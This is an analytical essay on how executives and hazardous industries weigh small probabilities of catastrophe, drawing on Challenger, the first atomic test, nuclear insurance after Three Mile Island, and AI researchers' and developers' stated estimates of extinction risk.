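Power raised people's ratings of their own risk-taking by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale but had no detectable effect in either game. Among participants who did the memory task and were then asked how powerful they felt, 46% could identify the hypothesis from a list and state it correctly. That fell to 7% among those who had real power, or watched someone use it, and were not asked that question. The null result is limited because handing out lottery tickets for a few minutes is very different from running a company for ten years.

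Another early finding also failed to replicate. An experiment with 42 people had suggested that standing in an expansive "power pose" increased financial risk-taking. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested this again with 200 people and an experimenter who didn't know which pose each person had held. According to a summary by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, participants felt more powerful but did not take more risks.

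Some researchers dispute that power has only a weak effect on risk-taking. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* calls the link "well established", including for decisions about money. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 813 samples totaling nearly 270,000 participants, and supports the theory that powerful people pay more attention to rewards and less to threats, and act with less restraint. Power affected attention to rewards and similar outcomes more than it affected caution and attention to threats.

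The size of this meta-analysis doesn't remove the problem that Khademi and colleagues identified, because combining many studies can reproduce their shared bias. In a review they cite of 399 earlier experiments, 54% of the attempts to create power relied on memories, role-play or similar methods. Acting with less restraint also covers much more than accepting a small chance of disaster. Power may well make people bolder in some ways, but the paid tests give little reason to adjust for it separately when predicting how an AI executive will treat a 0.1% risk.

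### What pay and tenure reward

Executives with ordinary attitudes to risk may still take too much of it if their job rewards success and limits their losses from failure. For example, an executive with a stock option to buy a share for $100 gains from every rise above that price, but the option is worth nothing whether the price falls to $90 or the company collapses. The option therefore gives the executive no financial reason to prefer the smaller fall. An executive who owns shares outright loses money in both cases, and more in the collapse.

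Lefebvre and Vieider (2011) had participants play executives to test how pay affects risk-taking. Paying them in restricted company stock, which can't be sold freely, reduced excessive risk-taking but didn't eliminate it. Standard incentive theory could not explain the remaining risk-taking, and a model based on prospect theory did better. Even founders whose wealth is tied up in their own company may therefore take risks that are bad for its other owners. Company stock also can't fall below zero, so it gives founders no financial reason to consider harm to outsiders beyond what would make the stock worthless.

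Trout cites the sociologist John Downer, who argues that organizations struggle to hold managers accountable for very rare accidents because managers stay in a post for only a few years and companies must satisfy investors every quarter. If an executive oversees three releases a year for five years, each with an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5%. More than 98% of such executives would leave without having had a catastrophe, whether or not they had spent money on prevention.

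This argument applies less well to the founders who run AI companies. Several have led their companies much longer than an ordinary executive's term, and they would probably expect to still be in charge if a disaster occurred. But they still depend on investors, and a founder who delays a release will feel the effects within months.

### Trout's argument about AI companies

Trout combines these ideas to argue that AI companies are especially likely to neglect catastrophic risk. The industry is young, with standards that keep changing and no major accident to learn from. Many of its companies are start-ups, whose founders tend to be optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. Venture capitalists encourage these companies to grow quickly, and the companies manage risk more by intuition than by careful analysis. All this adds to the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic company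 tends to move first.

The evidence for these steps varies. The AI industry's youth is well documented. Trout also cites research by Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem on how companies handle catastrophic risk. It indicates that managers share many of the biases psychologists find in consumers, and that older firms tend to manage rare disasters better if their industry has already experienced some. This supports the concern about inexperience, although the research covers other industries.

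Trout relies on the review by Åstebro and colleagues and a survey of personality research for the psychology of founders. Both cover entrepreneurs in general, and Åstebro and colleagues are less certain that founders are overconfident than Trout's summary suggests. Most founders in such studies never build a large company, let alone one with thousands of employees and its own safety researchers. Those who succeed may be more capable than the rest, but lucky founders can also conclude from their success that their judgment is good.

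Trout gives no source for the claim that venture funding promotes risk-taking, but the logic is simple. If a fund invests equally in ten companies, nine of them fail, and the tenth returns 50 times its investment, the fund gets back five times what it invested. Its managers therefore want every founder to attempt something that will probably fail. This works because a failed start-up costs the fund no more than it invested and leaves the other nine unharmed. An AI catastrophe could destroy the whole portfolio and much else, so investors who understood the risk would not want founders to gamble in the same way. Trout also gives no evidence that investors press AI companies to accept such risks.

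The argument also fits some companies better than others. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to large, profitable corporations that can finance their own research, so they face less pressure from venture investors, though they may still feel it from shareholders and rivals. Trout compares AI companies with insurers, many of them more than a century old, which charge extra for uncertain risks and have survived disasters. Trout acknowledges that insurers also lack data on AI accidents, but they specialize in pricing rare losses, while AI companies have much other work to do.

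### The heads of AI companies

Only a few people head leading AI companies, and averages predict individuals poorly, so we could infer little about Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic even from a well-established difference between founders and employees. The people who become founders may also be different in AI, since some started their companies partly because they thought AI was dangerous. Studies of ordinary entrepreneurs contain no comparable group.

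The best starting assumption is that these leaders respond to stated probabilities much as other people do, sometimes ignoring small risks and sometimes overreacting to them. The comparisons with coffee executives and politicians provide no evidence that senior people reliably correct such errors. Founders are probably somewhat less averse to losses and more confident in their own control over events. Both traits would tend to make them accept more risk, but no study measures how much more when the loss is a catastrophe.

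The studies of managers also suggest that a company could depend less on its leader's temperament by deciding in advance what level of risk would stop a release. An executive who pays little attention to probabilities in a meeting might still follow a rule that uses them. Such a rule would make safety one of the targets managers watch, though the same executive may be able to change it when a rival gets ahead.

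## How other hazardous industries treated small probabilities of disaster

A 1977 NASA rule of this kind required that a space shuttle crew be able to end a flight safely after a failure in almost any system. In late 1982 managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the shuttle's booster rockets, acknowledged that certain joints in the boosters did not meet the rule. NASA headquarters waived the rule for these joints in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers later told investigators that headquarters did so to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied this. On 28 January 1986 one of the joints failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

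### Challenger

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman noted in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center 1 in 300, and an outside consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Optimism seems to have depended partly on who people worked for, not only on whether they were managers.

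NASA could have checked its figure against the record of other rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle carried two boosters, which doubles the risk of a booster failure on each flight. NASA officials answered that the rockets Ullian counted had no crews, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

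Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle, too few to show whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance of no losses in 24 flights. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two is about 39% if the engineers were right and about one in a million if the managers were.

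But the early flights had produced better evidence than a count of safe returns. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints, and the designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces how NASA and Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept that gas was reaching them. In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

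After finding more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not go deeper than 0.090 inches. A ring missing 0.095 inches, about 5% more, had still held in a laboratory test, so Marshall recorded that the damage was no reason to stop flying. Feynman pointed out that the formula behind such predictions came from fitting a curve to scattered data, and that erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" because one ring had eroded only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack.

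By August 1985 both organizations regarded the seals as a critical problem. Some of the long-term solutions would have taken several years, so grounding the shuttle would have been a large and certain loss. Managers from Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the work should go faster but that it was safe to keep flying. Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He later told the commission that he had voiced this concern, but not to the right people.

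The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the engineers' account of NASA's response, in which Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster program, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

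The managers had looked for a link between temperature and ring damage, but only among flights with damaged rings, where they found no pattern. Across all flights, rings had suffered heat damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

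The officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know the recent history of the joints, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers came to support launching. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol who knew or should have known of the hazard and did not tell senior officials.

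The sociologist Diane Vaughan went further in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that even those managers were not knowingly gambling. She called what happened the normalization of deviance. Each time engineers and managers found damage that the design did not allow for, they studied it, explained it, and widened the range they considered normal. They then judged the next flight against the wider range. In doing so, they mostly followed NASA's procedures.

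Feynman's account is harsher. He thought NASA's management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", though he left open whether it did so for outsiders or for itself. The difference matters for prevention, because penalties might deter managers who knowingly gamble but would do little for people who sincerely believe that the latest anomaly is normal. Those people need someone outside the group to hold them to the original standard. An AI company that loosens a safety threshold after a model crosses it could drift in the same way, even with a good technical reason for each change.

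After Challenger, NASA again came to accept a known hazard. For years it flew shuttles while foam broke off their fuel tanks, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the investigations of both accidents, saw "echoes" of Challenger in the second.

### The first atomic test

In 1942 physicists planning the American atomic bomb worried that its heat might set off nuclear fusion in the air or the oceans and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton's first reaction, which Polborn quotes from his memoir, was that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take any such chance. In the earlier formula, his break-even probability was zero. He then reportedly settled on a limit of three in a million, the calculated probability was slightly lower, and the project continued.

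The story may not be accurate. Polborn takes it from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the bomb, and the figure goes back to a magazine interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the question, was convinced at the time that there was no danger, and in 1976 he denied that it had ever been a matter of probabilities. Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the test that ignition would take a miracle, and put the chance of a miracle at 10%. So three in a million may be Compton's recollection, or Buck's version of it, rather than a limit that anyone applied.

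Polborn's objection would hold even if the story were true. In any model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or it doesn't. The uncertainty is about whether the physicists chose the right model, and Polborn suggests that a risk of perhaps 1% would have been more realistic. Suppose they were 99% sure that their theory covered the case, and that the chance of ignition was 1 in 100 if it did not. The risk would then be at least 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's limit, however small a number the theory produced. To get below the limit, they would have had to be about 99.97% sure of the theory. Bomb designers did make mistakes about the underlying physics, as with the hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times its calculated force.

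A calculation's conclusion can survive such mistakes if its margin is wider than the largest plausible error. An explosion two and a half times stronger than predicted will ignite nothing if ignition would require an explosion a thousand times stronger. For the O-rings, NASA had a margin of 5% and used a formula that could be wrong by a factor of two. An AI developer who reports a very small probability of catastrophe should likewise be able to say how wrong the safety tests would have to be to change that conclusion.

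Compton weighed the risk against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered two months before the test in July 1945. His limit on acceptable risk should then have become stricter, unless he thought defeating Japan sooner mattered as much as preventing a Nazi victory. AI developers who accept a risk because a rival is close behind have the same reason to reconsider if the rival falls further behind.

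Much larger explosions have since failed to ignite the atmosphere, so the fear was unfounded. But that is weak evidence about whether the decision was reasonable when the scientists made it, because a test with a 1% risk of catastrophe would still have ended well 99 times in 100.

### How low to set the bar

Price concludes from Challenger that, in general, the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He calls this rule "Big bang, low bar" and uses it to criticize commentators who dismiss the idea that AI could destroy humanity, particularly a 2023 editorial in *Nature*.

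The rule puts a heavier burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who notes that emergency rooms admit many people who aren't having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Criminal courts would rather acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price argues that wrongly dismissing an existential risk is far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so an expert who dismisses one must show very high certainty.

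For AI, Price suggests a limit based on air travel. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk to the species. The safety staff's estimate of 0.1% in the earlier example is 10,000 times higher.

Even this limit is lenient by the logic of the rule. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, compared with 0.00002 for an airliner with 200 people aboard. To match the flight's expected deaths, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 400 trillion, which no company could demonstrate for any product.

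This leads to an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster makes any probability matter, anyone can block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price imagines a NASA official asking, "When do you want us to launch – never?" Price accepts that the point is reasonable, and answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI at present, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

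The second answer is stronger, since nobody needs a special theory of tiny probabilities to worry about a risk of 1% or 10%. But it makes the argument depend on those estimates, and Price acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree about them. He thinks the AI case differs from Challenger only in degree, because NASA had no large statistical trials either. However, NASA did have Ullian's count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes.

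A risk can also justify an investigation without justifying a halt to the project. NASA would have lost little by waiting for warmer weather, as Thiokol's engineers asked. Stopping AI development would mean losing far more if AI can deliver the medical advances in Jones's model. Price's rule shows why a developer cannot ignore a 0.1% risk, but whether to delay still depends on what would be lost and how much the delay would reduce the danger.

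### After Three Mile Island

Some industries have come to give rare disasters more weight, and American nuclear power is the best-documented example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed no one directly, but the political reaction slowed the industry's growth and damaged its profits.

The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned study from 1975, put the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Trout compares this with a 1981 analysis of insurance premiums, which implied that insurers expected such an accident once in 400 reactor-years. For an industry with 100 reactors, the first estimate means one accident every 200 years, and the second means one every four years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the actual rate.

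Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk in advance. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the 1981 analysis came two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers already had an accident to learn from. Premiums also normally include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so they imply a higher risk than insurers actually estimate.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act required operators to carry liability insurance, made it clearer who would have to pay, and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. It also capped total liability, so companies deciding how much to spend on safety still did not face the full cost of the worst accidents. In 1975 Congress made all operators share any costs of a major accident that exceeded one operator's insurance.

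From 1975, every operator had a financial reason to care how safely the others ran their plants. Yet the operators did not set up an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. Trout argues that this was because they would have to pay their share only after an accident, so the cost remained as remote as the accident.

After 1979, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, studies accidents and grades each operator. The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the institute and uses its inspections to help set premiums. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, but it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke licences. Trout, drawing on a history by Joseph Rees, considers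 this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, and stresses that the threat of government action helped to sustain it.

The operators cooperated because an accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. Rees called them "hostages of each other". But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide problems together. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle before more came out.

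AI companies also share a reputation and have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, though Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. Competition makes cooperation on safety harder. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so they could teach another utility to run its reactor safely without losing customers. An AI company that shares what it knows may help a direct rival, and an agreement between rivals to slow down could break antitrust law.

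The timing suggests that the accident at Three Mile Island did more to change behavior than the insurance that preceded it. In the experiments on near misses, people often felt reassured when a disaster was narrowly avoided. Three Mile Island had the opposite effect, perhaps because the owner lost a reactor and nobody could count the event as a success. Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem found in *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018) that older firms manage rare disasters better if their industry has already had some. These firms may have learned from the disasters, or the careless firms may have gone bankrupt, leaving survivors that were careful all along. The AI industry is too young to have benefited from either process.

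### Insuring AI developers

Trout wants governments to make the few companies building the most capable AI systems buy insurance against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion and would have to include disasters that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. Companies could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer like the one nuclear operators have. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

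The proposal addresses several of the problems described earlier. Executives may ignore a loss that will probably never happen while they are in charge, but they would have to pay a premium every year. An insurer that covers only a few companies, and would lose billions in a catastrophe, has good reason to inspect them. A mutual could also pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would also benefit. Trout accepts that no one can insure against human extinction, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely.

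The premium might have little effect on a release decision. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured amount for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for policies much above $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. The company in the earlier example gains $5 billion by releasing now, so it would release anyway, especially if it owed the same premium whether it released or waited. The insurer's influence would have to come mostly from its power to refuse cover or demand particular safeguards first, since the company could not legally operate without a policy.

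Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI products and could benefit if more people saw insurance as a way to regulate AI. But Trout also reports much of the opposing evidence.

Some insurers have failed to reduce harm or have even increased it. One study found that more car insurance led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than to treat workers better. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped companies bury damaging information after an attack. A liability insurer saves money when its customer isn't found responsible, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout therefore wants developers to be liable for these catastrophes even when nobody can prove negligence, which would reduce the incentive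 to hide evidence of it.

Studies of pollution insurance find that it sometimes increases small, frequent spills but reduces rare, catastrophic ones, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. That favors an insurance rule limited to catastrophes, though insurers have far more experience with storage tanks than with AI.

Insurers can also overlook a danger entirely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers coped fairly well with the COVID-19 pandemic because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered businesses against interruption took heavy losses because most had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price a risk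 reasonably well even with little data, but only once they have recognized it.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such risks in advance. It aims to counter the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. American terrorism insurers already have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one official exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a specified morning, with the wind from the southwest. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write similarly detailed scenarios of AI disasters while a separate group of underwriters estimated their likelihood and cost. They expect this to lower some estimates as well as raise others, because a detailed scenario can also expose weak points in an implausible fear. They keep the two groups apart partly because a vivid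 story can seem more likely than it is.

### The decisions nobody investigates

Investigators studied the decision to launch Challenger because the shuttle was destroyed. Suppose that managers overrule a safety warning 1,000 times, and each time the risk of disaster is 2%. About 20 disasters follow, and in every one the investigators find an overruled warning. Nobody goes back to study the other 980 decisions. Anyone who studied only the 20 disasters would conclude that overruling a warning usually ends badly, when it did so only one time in 50. They also couldn't tell whether the managers were wrong to accept a 2% risk, because that depends on what the managers gained from the other 980 decisions.

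In his appendix, Feynman also examined Challenger's main engines, which did not fail, and found the same drift in their safety rules. The original rule let an engine part fly for only half as long as two test samples had run without failing. NASA came to allow certain blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that point. Civil aviation regulators count a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA later counted only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. This suggests that the drift was common at NASA, not limited to the boosters. It also shows that an organization can loosen its standards for years without an accident, which is why people inside it find the practice easy to defend.

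Successful caution is also hard to recognize. In the late 1990s, insurers refused to cover losses from the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and pressed their customers to fix it. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but that outcome doesn't show whether the repairs prevented serious damage or the danger was never that great. An AI company that delayed a release and saw no catastrophe would have the same difficulty showing its investors that the delay was worthwhile.

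To judge how well organizations handle small probabilities of disaster, researchers would need the estimates and objections people recorded before decisions that turned out well, not only before disasters. AI developers could start collecting these records by writing down, before every release, what each group of staff thinks the risk is and who disagrees.

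## What AI developers say the probability is

AI companies seldom publish their staff's estimates of the risk from a particular release. The closest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers and public statements by people at the companies. Many of the stated probabilities are 10% or more, at least 100 times the 0.1% in the earlier example. But most describe the total danger from AI over years or decades, and the main surveys did not set out to sample the people who build the most capable systems.

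### Surveys of researchers

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, dates from October 2023 and covers 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, half of the respondents answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so the median answer was 10% or higher for at least one wording.

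Of these researchers, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They collected 4,260 responses in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online, and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. Of those asked, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

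The two surveys are consistent, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that seem nearly certain. But a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who believed that figure and gave it full weight would find it hard to name misinformation or lost jobs as the greater worry. Perhaps the researchers in the second survey thought extinction was much less likely. Or perhaps many researchers will state a probability when asked, but that has little influence on what they worry about.

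*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates from 272 specialists for a much shorter period, late 2025 to late 2030. The specialists came from the AI industry, universities, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations took no new precautions. They gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design, and gave competition between developers 16.6%.

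These specialists were estimating a milder event than extinction. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm to things like democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, and the damage in the earlier example is 1,000 times larger. The researchers caution that a small change in the definitions could move a risk from one side of 10% to the other.

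People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of a small summit for leaders in that field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. Some attendees thought disempowerment far more likely than extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%. The organizers had invited people who already considered these risks important, so a high median is unsurprising.

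*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These policy opinions can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. One researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of catastrophe, another only if the risk were 20%, and a third because of lost jobs.

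These samples probably include few people who build frontier systems, the most capable AI at the time. In the survey by O’Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organizations, and the other 23% included government staff and employees of every kind of company. The largest group of frontier developers to make a joint statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but they gave no probability.

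### Statements from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" might mean a probability of 1% or 50%. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear.

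Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. But according to Common Dreams, he considered the risk from present models low and expected the danger to come from further development. His estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company calls the risk from its current models low.

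Current and former researchers at Google DeepMind have given similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at 10% or more, a level he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If that figure covers the whole future, Nanda may think the next decade is much safer than Hubinger does. At a summit on 23 October, Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June 2026, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three and said that the outcome "depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

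Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. That month he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Humanity might survive a takeover, so neither statement is an estimate of extinction. He also said in September that he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment" (better ways to make AI act as its developers intend). In that case, he wrote, most people could die.

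Chief executives had already given figures of this size. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Axios in 2025 that things had a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, put the risk as high as 20% in early 2025. Their estimates are especially relevant to release decisions because both men have run companies that build frontier models, whereas Hubinger and Nanda are researchers. But "really, really badly" could include outcomes far less severe than extinction, so Amodei's 25% does not show that he is more worried than Hubinger.

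### Why people who state such numbers continue

If these executives and researchers mean what they say, they see the danger and are building AI anyway. This fits Katja Grace's account of developers better than Yudkowsky's, in which they are making a mistake. Yudkowsky could answer that both accounts apply, because someone who says 25% is still badly mistaken if the true figure is 90%.

Some developers may think the benefits justify the risk. In one version of Jones's model, faster growth and a halved death rate would justify a 29% chance of extinction. A developer who expects great medical advances could therefore believe Hubinger's 10% estimate and still think that building AI is good for humanity, but most of the people exposed to the risk have not been asked whether they agree.

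Others may find each release acceptable, because a 10% total risk spread evenly over 300 independent releases is only about 0.035% per release. The company in the earlier example would accept that even if it counted everyone's gains and losses, since its break-even probability would then be 0.055%. But Hubinger thinks a few later releases would carry most of the risk, and a developer who had become used to approving releases would eventually have to recognize one of these riskier releases.

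A developer's decision may also have little effect on the total risk. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if the company continues and a 21% chance if it stops, because less careful rivals would then take the lead. On these estimates, continuing lowers the risk by one percentage point. If both figures were twice as high, the difference would also double, which would strengthen the case for continuing. The decision depends on the difference between the two probabilities, but people who state a total risk rarely give both. Executives also have a strong personal reason to believe that their company makes the world safer, since the belief lets them keep their position and wealth.

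*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes another ambiguity in these estimates. One person may give a high probability because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If most people mean the second but everyone assumes they mean the first, high estimates could discourage efforts to prevent the catastrophe. A developer who hears colleagues say 25% might then conclude that slowing down is pointless, when those colleagues meant that nobody had tried it yet.

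### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many of the probabilities that developers state don't seem to be firm beliefs, which weakens the argument that they know the risk. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement compares the exchange of these figures in Silicon Valley to trading baseball cards. Someone who repeats a number because colleagues use it may never have considered what it implies about their work.

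The 2023 survey offers more direct evidence that wording can strongly affect such estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The form of the answer also mattered. On the tasks question, researchers who named a year for each given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each given year put it 34 years away.

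These questions were about timing, but estimates of extinction risk are at least as uncertain. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding a few who answered zero, the middle 90% of their answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, a nearly 400,000-fold difference. An average of those answers would not be very precise.

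A loosely held estimate is still some evidence of what a person believes. An executive who says 25% might say 10% or 40% on another day, but would probably not say one in a million. At 10%, 25% or 40%, the executive could not credibly claim to have been unaware of a serious risk. But the estimate doesn't show how much weight the executive gives the risk, because people may respond in much the same way to probabilities that differ by a factor of 1,000, as they did in the experiments on insurance.

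Some critics think the warnings are advertising, because saying that a product might kill everyone implies that it is powerful. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to market Anthropic through fear. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. O'Donovan and colleagues argue more generally that people should be skeptical of AI risk assessments by those with a financial or political stake in the technology.

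Some of the evidence is hard to explain as publicity. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had nothing to advertise, and half of them gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Coxon had already resigned when he spoke, and he wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He also said that executives sounded more alarmed in private than in public, whereas they should sound calmer in private if they were exaggerating in public. Still, a sincere warning can be good for business, and Coxon is only one witness. Someone who leaves a company in protest may remember the conversations that support the decision.

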